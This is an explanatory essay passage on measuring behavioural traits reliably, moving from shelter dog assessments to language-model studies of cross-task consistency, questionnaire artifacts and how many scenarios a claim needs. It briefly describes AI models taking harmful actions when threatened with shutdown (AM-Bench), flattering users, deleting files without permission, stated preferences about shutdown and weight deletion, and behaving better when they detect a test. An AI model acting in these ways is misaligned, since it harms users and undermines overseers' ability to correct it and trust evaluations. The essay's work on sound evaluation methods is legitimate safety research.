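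Some newer tools don't try to predict behaviour at home. *Development and Validation of an Observational Behavior Tool (LIFE™) for Assessing Canine* (Herron, Martin and Dowling-Guyer, 2026) describes a tool that scores how well a dog is coping during ordinary handling, walks and meetings, without provoking it. Pairs of trained staff agreed closely, with an average reliability of 0.89. But in 49% of assessments, the dog's rating in its kennel differed from its rating on a leash. If moving from the kennel to a leash so often changes how well a dog copes, it is not surprising that moving to a new home can change its behaviour too.

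### The case for keeping evaluations

Defenders of behavioral evaluations mostly accept that the tests predict aggression poorly. *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters* (Paterson, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) argues that they are still useful when combined with the dog's history and staff observations. An evaluation can help staff match a dog to a family, choose dogs for training, and notice when a dog or the whole shelter has a welfare problem.

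Evaluations are better suited to these purposes, because they predict friendliness and fear best and because mistakes do less harm. A dog loses little if a shelter wrongly concludes that it is timid and recommends a quiet home, but it may die if the shelter wrongly concludes that it is dangerous. For some of these uses, the evaluation doesn't need to predict behaviour at home. A dog that panics when someone touches its feet needs careful handling by the shelter's vet, however it behaves in a home later.

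Testing also takes time that shelters could spend in other ways. According to Maddie's Fund (2016), an American foundation that supports animal shelters, its research director Sheila D'Arpino took the coin-flip paper as a reason to stop testing obviously friendly dogs, not to stop assessing altogether. Shelters could put friendly dogs up for adoption at once and keep foster homes and training for dogs they are unsure about. Some tests may not be worth running. In *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* (2018), nine shelters tested dogs for food guarding for two months, then left the test out for two months. Clay and colleagues report that injuries to staff, volunteers and adopters were rare and that leaving out the test made no difference.

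Patronek and Bradley would replace provocative tests with walks, training and play with other dogs, which they expect to show more of a dog's normal character. These activities are kinder and spread observation over many days. But staff who use them to decide which dogs are safe are still predicting from behaviour in a shelter, and those predictions need checking against how the dogs behave in homes as much as predictions from a formal test do.

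## What holds across tasks in language models

To apply the animal design to a language model, a researcher needs a counterpart for each part of it.

| In an animal study | In a language-model study | What averaging over several removes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Run: one sampled response to one scenario | The luck of the sampling |
| Test, such as the open field | Scenario or kind of task, such as repairing a program | Reactions peculiar to that task |
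| Occasion, such as a Tuesday | Conversation or deployment setting | The influence of earlier messages, or of the software around the model |
| Animal | Model | Nothing, since the models are what the researcher compares |

As with animals, some of the variance between language models is consistent across tasks and some is specific to particular tasks. A model may be more cautious than others on every task or only on medical ones, just as a rat may be timid everywhere or only in the maze.

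### Where a model is not like an animal

Unlike a mouse in the plus-maze, a model can face the same scenario any number of times without remembering it, but the extra runs may add very little. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone through wind, assess a patient and invest money, repeating each situation 30 times with the memory cleared. On the drone and patient tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the danger almost the same in all 30 runs of each situation, so the last 29 added almost no information about the model.

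An experimenter can order another 40 rats, but only dozens of language models are widely used, so the number of models limits the sample size. A correlation of 0.5 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86, and running each model more times will not narrow it much. With 80 models, the interval is 0.31 to 0.65.

Even that assumes the 80 models are independent, but developers often release several sizes or versions built from similar data with similar training. If the 80 were 20 families of four near-identical models, the interval would be about as wide as for 20 models. Rats from the same litter pose the same problem, but an experimenter can take one animal from each litter and still have plenty of animals.

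It is also unclear what counts as one individual. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, separates a model's "core", its architecture and trained weights, from its "shell", which includes its standing instructions, tools and conversation history. Jeong defines the same core in a different shell as a different agent, which may have a different temperament. If a company tests a bare model and then sells it inside a customer-service program, the results may not hold there, just as a dog's results in a shelter kennel may not hold in a home.

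### Three filters on 318 features

The fullest evidence on what holds across tasks comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They studied agents, models that work through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser. They collected 345,667 records of such work that others had already published, rather than writing their own scenarios. They discarded records that were too short, had no identifiable setting or came from unsuitable models, which left 213,796. Dropping very small groups and models seen on only one kind of task left 179,747. They then took at most 30 records from each combination of model, task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The resulting 27,803 records cover 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses.

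Zhao and colleagues computed 318 features for each record. Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, executing or reflecting, and 211 features describe how often, when and in what order these activities occur. The other 107 come from a program that counts kinds of words. The researchers then subtracted the average effect of each task and harness, so that a model would not look terse merely because it had mostly done programming. After that, they kept only the features that passed three filters.

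| Filter | Calculation | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable within a task | Split each model's records on a task into random halves, correlate the halves' averages, and apply the Spearman-Brown formula | 0.70 | 179 |
| Holds across tasks | Correlate the models' averages on one task with their averages on another, for every usable pair of tasks | 0.30 | 118 |
| Separates models | Find the share of variation among single records that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

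The second filter tests whether a feature is consistent across tasks, the kind of consistency Epstein and Mischel argued about in people. Zhao and colleagues set the minimum correlation at 0.30, Mischel's figure for what correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed. About a third of the features that were stable within a task, 61 in all, failed this filter. A researcher who had studied only one task could have mistaken any of them for a general trait.

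Among the 79 features that passed every test, stability within a task averages 0.94 and the correlation between tasks averages 0.49. For a typical feature in this group, roughly half of the lasting difference between models on one task is general, and the rest is specific to that task. Both averages are much higher than the corresponding figures Mischel and Peake found in students, 0.65 and 0.13. The comparison favors the models, however, because Zhao and colleagues measured the same feature in every task, such as the use of "we", while Mischel and Peake compared different behaviors, such as keeping a room tidy and handing in essays on time. The 0.49 average also excludes every feature that failed a test.

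A single record is still weak evidence about a model. For the surviving features, differences between models account for, on average, only about a fifth of the variation among single records. This is lower than the 0.37 for animals, but that figure came from repeating the same measurement, whereas these records come from many different tasks.

The third filter also removes any tendency that all models share. If every model flattered its users to the same degree, flattery would not pass the filter, just as a test for food guarding has no repeatability in a shelter where no dog guards its food. A regulator may care more about these shared tendencies than about the differences between models that the method finds.

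### Six factors in how agents work and write

Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to reduce the surviving features to six dimensions, two from actions and four from words.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
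| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 |
| Absolutist | Uses "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 |

The names are broader than the features they describe. A model is called "responsible" if it writes politely and addresses the reader, which is not evidence that it should be trusted with someone's money.

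Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task each time, to see whether any single task had produced the factors. The planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged every time. The word factors were less stable, and the analysis produced four of them in only half of the repetitions. The absolutist factor was the weakest and changed greatly when they removed the software engineering task.

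The planful factor is steady partly because its measures are arithmetically linked. When a model plans more, the share of steps spent planning, the share of early steps spent planning and the chance that planning follows planning all rise together. Similarly, a rat that never urinated was automatically assigned the longest delay in Tachibana's data.

The labels behind it are also weak. A person independently labelled 56 steps, and agreement with the labelling model was only 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random errors average out over thousands of steps, but if the labelling model mistakes a certain writing style for planning, a model with that style will appear to plan a lot in every task. Some companies also keep a model's reasoning private, so any planning in it would be missing from the records. The word factors don't depend on the labels,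 so they are better evidence that something carries across tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the published scores, once with its release date and once without. On five of the six factors, the two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, less than the 1.1 expected for two models picked at random. On the absolutist factor, they differ by 3.0. If these are the same model, the five scores are usable but rough, and the absolutist score depends heavily on which records went into it.

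Models from the same family can have very similar or quite different scores. The three Llama models have nearly identical energetic scores, while two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four months apart, differ by almost two standard deviations on planfulness. Some of the differences are generational, with newer models scoring much lower on the responsible factor (correlation with release date −0.68) and higher on planfulness (0.42). Planful models also succeed more often (0.38), but this may be because newer models are better at the tasks for other reasons.

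### Questionnaires that agree only with themselves

Many researchers have tried to measure a model's traits more easily by giving it a personality questionnaire made for people. These questionnaires usually measure the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Zhao and colleagues compared such scores with their six factors and found an average correlation of 0.11, ignoring sign. The energetic factor correlated with extraversion at 0.07. The responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, although a positive correlation would be expected. With so few models, the true correlation between energetic behaviour and extraversion could be as high as about 0.3, but the data rule out a strong one.

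The questionnaires might fail because they ask about human matters, such as enjoying parties. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Contreras gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation. The answers formed five factors (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), each with a reliability of at least 0.93.

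Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary requests. A panel of three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample. The tested models' questionnaire scores correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noisy ratings can't explain this, since the people and the panel agreed with each other at 0.51. People rated guardedness most reliably, yet their ratings of it correlated with the questionnaire at −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models, several of them related. The questionnaire's verbosity score also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

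Twenty requests are a small sample of behaviour, and a broader one might raise these figures somewhat. But Contreras found a similar problem within the questionnaire. Some items asked directly about a tendency, while others described a situation and offered four responses. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Thirty repetitions made each score very precise, but it still applied only to its own format.

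Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, identified one source of this false consistency: a bias towards agreeing or disagreeing with statements regardless of their content. A neuroticism scale contains statements such as "I worry about things" and reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both scores in the middle of the scale for neuroticism and has a bias of one point towards agreeing. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of statement reflects the trait, and the distance of their mean from the middle of the scale reflects the bias.

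Ordinary and reversed neuroticism items should correlate negatively. Their averages correlated at −0.82 across 20,993 people but at +0.68 across 56 models, which suggests a bias towards giving similar answers whatever the item says. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models on the Big Five to this bias, compared with 9–16% between people. Across 29 scales and tasks, those with fewer reversed items looked more reliable, with a correlation of −0.95. The bias affects every item, so adding more items of the same kind won't remove it.

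Behavioural tasks can have the same fault. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours B will appear to prefer risk. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but did not disappear. It probably can't explain all of Contreras's result, because some of the guardedness items were reverse-scored and the models answered both kinds fairly consistently.

### The same conversation and a new one

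Two measures can agree because they were taken in the same conversation, just as two tests of a rat can agree because they were run on the same bad afternoon. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how 11 models described their intentions and how they then behaved in four tasks, one of which measured sycophancy, the habit of going along with other people's views. They asked specific questions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game it was about to play. They ran the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones.

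For each model, they varied the standing instructions, the sampling randomness and the policy described in the questions, then correlated answers with behaviour across about 54 settings. The last column gives the correlation between behaviour in the first arrangement and in the second.

| Behaviour | Link with answers, same conversation | Link with answers, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
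|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy when the questions were no longer in view. The models' answers stayed fairly consistent (0.59), so their behaviour must have changed. Reading questions about agreeing with others had apparently influenced how much the models then agreed. The link for honesty mostly survived. The link for implicit bias also mostly survived, although it ran in an odd direction, with settings that produced stronger intentions to be fair also producing more stereotyped responses. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour whether or not the questions were in view.

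Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall between self-descriptions and behaviour in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different characters to play. This made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour for any model that had lost it.

These correlations compare settings of one model, whereas those of Zhao and colleagues compare different models. The −0.02 therefore means that a sycophancy score obtained after one kind of conversation may not describe the same model after another, not that all models are equally sycophantic. The links that survived could come from the standing instructions, which were the same in both conversations, rather than from the model's training, just as a rat might behave similarly in two tests because both were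 run under the same lamp.

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, first in neutral conditions and then after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had been through one of six events, such as a divorce. Across 39,240 records, scores were steady in neutral conditions but sometimes shifted substantially when the context changed. After GPT-4o-mini was told it had been through a divorce, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and its extraversion score fell by 10.3.

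A model told that it has just divorced may be answering as a divorced person would, which is closer to following an instruction than to a change of temperament. A shift in the average score also doesn't show that the models' ranking changed, and four models are too few to tell whether it did. The paper's text describes a large effect of divorce on Claude Sonnet 4, but its summary table shows almost none, so the reported effect sizes may be unreliable.

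When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini alone in various places, its conscientiousness score typically fell by about two points. The drop was nearly 20 points in several places when the model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The weights were the same, so the bare model's score would have been a poor guide to the agent built from it.

### General tendencies and narrow ones

The evidence for broad traits includes behavior as well as writing style. Sun and colleagues asked each model how dangerous a situation was and then recorded how boldly it acted, to distinguish overlooking a risk from accepting it. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks, even though the tasks included activities as different as flying a drone and assessing a patient.

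The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Without it, the models' order agrees perfectly across the three tasks, but Sun and colleagues knew which model to leave out only because they had seen the results. With all six, the order in the drone task correlates at 0.33 with the order in each of the other tasks. The models' order was less consistent across tasks when they were ranked by how sharply they became more careful as danger rose.

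There is also some evidence that one internal cause can affect a model's behavior in many situations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found patterns of activity inside one small model that they could strengthen or weaken to change, for example, how agreeable its advice was across varied situations. Because they produced these tendencies by intervening, the result shows that a model can have a broad trait, but not that models differ in such a trait without intervention.

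However, some familiar trait words seem to cover several tendencies. Jeong measured two kinds of compliance in nine small models, following formatting instructions and giving up an opinion under pressure, and found a correlation of 0.002 between them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample of nine is too small to rule out a correlation of 0.6, and the models in a pilot had all followed formatting instructions about equally well, which left few differences to correlate.

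*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) has stronger evidence because it reports an intervention. The researchers changed how much a model praised its users without changing how readily it agreed with their mistakes, including in more realistic tests. They conclude that improving one measure of sycophancy may not improve another. Averaging scores for praise and agreement would be like averaging the apes' persistence at the buttons with their interest in the enrichment box.

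Both readings are partly right, but for different kinds of tendency. The best evidence for general traits concerns how agents write and, less certainly, how they plan. For honesty, sycophancy and caution, which matter more for safety, researchers have mostly shown consistency within one task or format. That consistency often disappeared when they changed the format or the conversation. It is reasonable to expect a model that narrates every step while repairing a program to do the same while booking a flight, but there is much less reason to expect that a model won't flatter because it holds to a correct answer under pressure.

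## How many scenarios a claim about a language model needs

The number of scenarios needed depends on the claim and ranges from a handful to several thousand. A researcher might claim that one model is more honest than another, that a model admits its mistakes about half the time, or that it never deletes files without permission. Each of these claims needs its own calculation.

### Five ways of asking about the same preferences

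Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, gives the most useful figures for comparing models. Hung tested eight models on 15 outcomes that a language model might care about, such as being shut down, losing its memory between conversations or working under human oversight. Each model was given all 15 outcomes in five kinds of test. In the first, the model chose between two outcomes, and in the second, it predicted which it would choose. The third and fourth offered the model points along with a penalty that rose in steps, described in numbers in one test and in words in the other, and Hung recorded where the model stopped taking the points. In the fifth, the model gave the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another. Hung ran each kind of test five times.

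Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the final analysis covers five. Each way of asking corresponds to a test in an animal battery and each repeat to a trial. Hung used generalizability theory to split up the variation, and three of the resulting variances matter for saying how models differ in their preferences. Differences between models that hold across the ways of asking have a variance of 0.0279. Differences that depend on the way of asking have a variance of 0.1963, and changes from one repeat to the next have 0.3279. With w ways of asking and r repeats of each, the generalizability coefficient is

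G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/w + 0.3279/(w × r))

| Ways of asking | One repeat of each | Five repeats of each | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Most researchers who measure preferences ask in only one way. Repeating the question that way reduces only the last term of the formula, so the coefficient can never exceed 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.12. Hung's full design, with five ways of asking and five repeats of each, reaches 0.35. Reaching 0.80 takes about 38 ways of asking with five repeats each, or 29 with unlimited repeats.

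Finding out which outcomes a particular model prefers takes far fewer ways of asking than finding out how its preferences differ from those of other models, because the models are fairly similar. The preferences that all the models share, which have a variance of 0.1883, now count as signal, while disagreements between the ways of asking that affect every model alike (0.3124) count as error. With Hung's variances, five ways with five repeats give a coefficient of 0.65, and about 11 ways are enough for 0.80.

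The average over 15 outcomes also hides large differences between them. The last column below is derived from the coefficients Hung calculated for each outcome.

| Outcome | Coefficient, five ways and five repeats | Ways needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.89 | 3 |
| Receiving criticism | 0.77 | 6 |
| What its successor is like | 0.75 | 7 |
| Engaging work | 0.62 | 13 |
| Shutdown | 0.31 | 46 |
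| Timing of its retirement | 0.09 | About 200 |
| Deletion of its weights | 0.00 | No number |

Three other outcomes also scored zero: a model having less computing power, being able to leave a distressing conversation, and keeping its memory between conversations. A score of zero doesn't mean that the models gave the same answers. How the models compared on the deletion of their weights depended heavily on how they were asked, and Hung could detect no difference between them that held across all five ways of asking.

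The basic finding is more secure than the exact numbers. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the way of asking made no difference. Noise alone made it seem responsible for 28% of the differences between models on average, and never more than 44%, compared with 88% in the real data. But leaving out one model or one way of asking can move the ceiling of 0.12 to anywhere between 0.07 and 0.22, which would change the required 38 considerably. The result for human oversight is the best of 15, each based on only five models, so it is probably somewhat overstated. Hung did the work alone in a short research sprint and collected all the answers in under two hours. The study also concerns stated preferences, which may not match what a model does, so the 38 can't serve as a general rule for temperament, though it is a warning about relying on a single format.

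### When ten tasks are enough

Behaviour that carries over better from one task to another needs fewer tasks. Zhao and colleagues kept only those features of agents' behaviour on which models' scores correlated at 0.30 or more between tasks. If c is that correlation, rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80:

number of tasks = 4 × (1 − c) / c

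A feature that only just passes, with a correlation of 0.30, needs ten tasks. At 0.49, the average for the features they kept, five are enough. At 0.13, the correlation between different kinds of conscientious behaviour in the Carleton students, a feature would need 27.

A "task" here is a whole kind of work, such as software engineering, and each model's score on it is an average over many records. A researcher who tests each kind of work with only one scenario, run a few times, will get noisier scores and lower correlations. If noise lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.15, the number of tasks needed rises from 10 to 23.

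With only ten models, an estimated correlation of 0.30 is very uncertain. The true correlation could be high enough for two tasks to suffice, or it could be zero, in which case no number of tasks would give a reliable ranking.

Results from one measure don't transfer safely to another, even within one set of scenarios. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 voice agents, reports that 4% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure and the field of work, came from particular systems doing unusually well or badly in particular scenarios. Some measures, such as the agent's conciseness, were stable with one run of each scenario.

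### How often one model does something

A claim about how often a single model does something requires testing the model in enough scenarios, because its behaviour can vary greatly between them. For example, it might admit a mistake in 90% of runs when the mistake is harmless and in 20% when admitting it would anger a customer. Such a claim doesn't require testing other models for comparison.

Suppose that a model admits mistakes half the time on average, and that its rates in different scenarios have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a variance of 0.09. Each run is scored 1 if the model admits the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. With an average of 0.5, the variance of one run in a randomly chosen scenario is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between scenarios account for 0.09 of this, which leaves 0.16 for differences between runs of the same scenario. With s scenarios and N runs in total,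 spread evenly, the standard error of the measured rate is

standard error = √(0.09/s + 0.16/N)

A researcher who can afford 1,000 runs could use them in several ways:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error | Rough 95% range around a measured rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

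The first design measures the model's rate in one scenario to within about three percentage points, but it provides almost no information about the model's general rate. A researcher who treated all 1,000 runs as independent would report an error of about 0.016 for every design, but that figure is correct only for the last one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same split for tests that ask a model questions. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Collecting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the error variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but collecting more can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against making a model's answers less random to remove the noise between runs, because this can change the behaviour being measured and can push each question's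 score towards 0 or 1, which increases the differences between questions.

The formula helps judge an existing test. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as office agents would do something harmful when they discovered a threat to their work, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity for misconduct. They criticize earlier work for relying on three contrived scenarios. They used 35, one for each combination of five threats and seven industries, and ran each model 25 times in every scenario, or 875 runs per model.

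If a model's rates varied as in the invented example, its overall rate would have a standard error of about 0.05. Five runs of each scenario would have given almost the same precision (a standard error of 0.06) with a fifth of the runs. Spreading all 875 runs over 175 scenarios, five runs each, would have halved the error to under 0.03. Conclusions about one kind of threat are less certain, because only seven scenarios cover each kind and the standard error rises to about 0.12. Each combination of threat and industry also has only one story, so an unusually tempting story can make the whole combination look dangerous.

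These ranges rely on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it with fewer than a few hundred data points, and also finds problems when questions come in related groups. The approximation fails completely when a behavior appears in none of a model's runs. The sample then has no variation, so the calculated standard error is zero, as if the researcher had proved that the model would never behave that way.

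### Acts that never happened in the test

Suppose that a model would delete files without permission in a share p of all the situations it might meet. The chance that it does so in none of n independently chosen scenarios, each run once, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact limit for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The approximation to this limit works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the approximation to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications.

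| Independent scenarios, no deletions | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A rate of 0.1% may sound negligible, but an agent that carries out a million tasks would delete files a thousand times.

Repeating the same scenarios is no substitute for testing more of them. If a researcher runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and sees no deletions, deletion is probably very rare in those 20 situations. But the model could still delete files every time in as many as 14% of all situations, because 20 chosen at random would have a 5% chance of including none of the situations where it does. Dividing 3 by the 1,000 runs would wrongly put the limit at 0.3%, because the runs cover only 20 situations.

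Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result quickly loses value as the behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose that a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set. This result divides the odds that the model's true rate of harmful answers is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14. It divides the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 1.3, so it barely helps to tell those two rates apart.

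Researchers can do better than sampling at random if they know where to look. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a search for harmful behaviour succeeds with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed search then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 random prompts, none producing harmful behaviour, to shift the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% as much. But researchers seldom know how often their search would succeed with an unsafe model, and a failed search doesn't measure how often the behaviour will occur in use.

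Repeated runs can also help forecast rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of several hundred prompts would produce a harmful output, even when the model's usual answer was harmless. Most of the danger came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers took the ten highest, measured how fast the probabilities rose towards the top of the list, and extended the trend to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method gets more information from each prompt than counting failures does, but it assumes that the larger set comes from the same source as the smaller one, so a trend among requests for dangerous recipes can't be used to forecast file deletion.

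### What counts as a different scenario

A researcher can turn one scenario into a thousand by changing names and rephrasing sentences. If the model reacts to all of them in nearly the same way, they are worth little more than one. For m scenarios whose results correlate at c, the equivalent number of unrelated scenarios is

m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Twenty paraphrases whose results correlate at 0.9 give only as much information as 1.1 unrelated scenarios, and so do a thousand. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) makes this point about published test sets, in which near-duplicates make the sample look larger than it is. It notes that people who write adversarial tests often write many prompts around a single weakness.

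DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and questions about the same passage resemble each other. Miller shows that accounting for this makes the standard error three times as large, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions.

Two of Hung's five methods, asking a model to choose between outcomes and asking it to predict its choice, were nearly duplicates. Averaged over the models, the outcomes' scores under these two methods correlated at 0.99. The two versions of the points game, with costs in numbers and in words, correlated at 0.86. But choosing between outcomes correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and at −0.29 with the verbal one, though Hung couldn't rule out that the negative figure came from an error in the direction of the verbal scale. Someone who used only the first two methods might have concluded that the way of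 asking didn't matter. If the 38 ways needed for a reliability of 0.80 were mostly variations on these two, their reliability would fall far short of that.

Paraphrases are useful for checking whether wording matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses 141 safety questions and attributes less than 0.5% of the variation in scores to the wording of the prompt. Where wording matters this little, a few paraphrases are enough to confirm it, and the remaining effort is better put into testing different situations.

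To choose those situations, a researcher has to say which ones the claim covers. For the claim that a model admits its mistakes at work, scenarios might differ in the kind of work, how serious the mistake is, who would learn of it, whether anyone has asked about it, and how long the conversation has run. Varying only the kind of work would not test how the model reacts to the other conditions. Zhang and colleagues chose the seven industries in AM-Bench from data on where people already use AI, so the scenarios reflect real use better than if the industries had been picked at random.

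The scenarios should also represent each kind of situation in proportion to how often the model will encounter it. A researcher who writes only difficult dilemmas may learn a lot about how the model fails, but will overestimate how often it does. The researcher can reasonably include more of the rare, dangerous situations on purpose, if each of them gets less weight in the overall rate. Adding scenarios will not correct the estimate if signs of a test make the model behave better in all of them.

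### The scorer is part of the test

Most researchers have another language model score the responses, and its errors recur in every scenario. Adding questions doesn't remove a judge's preference for particular systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine such judges mark the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three sets of instructions). On questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, the coefficient with a single judge couldn't exceed 0.60 however many questions Anand used. When the analysis included only the six most modern judges, that limit rose to 0.80.

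Changing the scoring method helped more. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of marking each out of five, the limit for one judge rose to 0.99. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but researchers can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

The choice of judge affects a claim about one model's rate more than it affects a ranking, because the rate also depends on how strict the judge is. In the analysis of 141 safety questions, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variation in scores. If one judge would call 10% of a model's answers dishonest and another would call 30% dishonest, scoring a thousand scenarios with the first judge would give a precise estimate, but the two judges would still disagree.

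### Planning a test

A researcher can work out the numbers in advance with a small pilot study. It should use varied scenarios, several runs of each, and at least two judges on some of the responses. For a ranking, it also needs as many unrelated models as possible. The researcher should confirm that repeated runs are new. When Anand first tried to have judges score the same answers again, the requests went through a service that stored earlier replies, and 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

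The next step is to estimate the variances. Suppose, in a pilot with 30 scenarios and five runs of each, the variance among the 30 average rates is 0.122 and the average variance between runs of the same scenario is 0.16. As with the rats, part of the first variance is due to chance, here 0.16/5 = 0.032. Subtracting this leaves 0.09 for real differences between scenarios.

A pilot with few scenarios or judges gives a very rough estimate of variance. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated marks that three language models give to students' writing. The estimated variance due to differences in the models' strictness is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. Even with 30 scenarios, the true variance among the average rates could be nearly twice the estimate, so it is wise to plan for more scenarios than the calculation suggests.

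The researcher can then choose the numbers. To get a standard error of 0.05 with the variances from the pilot, 100 scenarios run once each would be enough, as would 49 run five times each. With unlimited runs it would still take 36. Which is cheapest depends on the cost of writing a scenario compared with running one:

best number of runs per scenario = √(cost of a scenario / cost of a run × variance between runs / variance between scenarios)

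If writing and checking a scenario costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(50 × 0.16/0.09), or about nine, which requires 44 scenarios. The researcher would use the generalizability coefficient instead of the standard error for a ranking, and the limit of 3/n for a rare act.

The researcher should test the claim on kinds of scenario that played no part in forming it. A random selection of the existing scenarios is too easy a check, because it contains the same kinds of situation. For example, Konca and Mehler (2026), in *What Do Digital Traces Predict?*, tried to predict the quality of university students' answers from the web pages the students had read while researching the questions online. Predictions looked considerably better when the researchers pooled all four tasks, partly because the tasks differed in their typical scores. When the researchers left out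 one task at a time and predicted how students would compare on it, the page features showed no significant relationship with performance.

Suppose a model seems to admit its mistakes. A researcher might develop the test with scenarios from programming and office work, and hold back scenarios involving medical advice and customer complaints. If the rate of admitting mistakes differs between the two sets by more than the standard errors can explain, the researcher can add the held-back scenarios to the test and hold back other kinds, or limit the claim to programming and office work.
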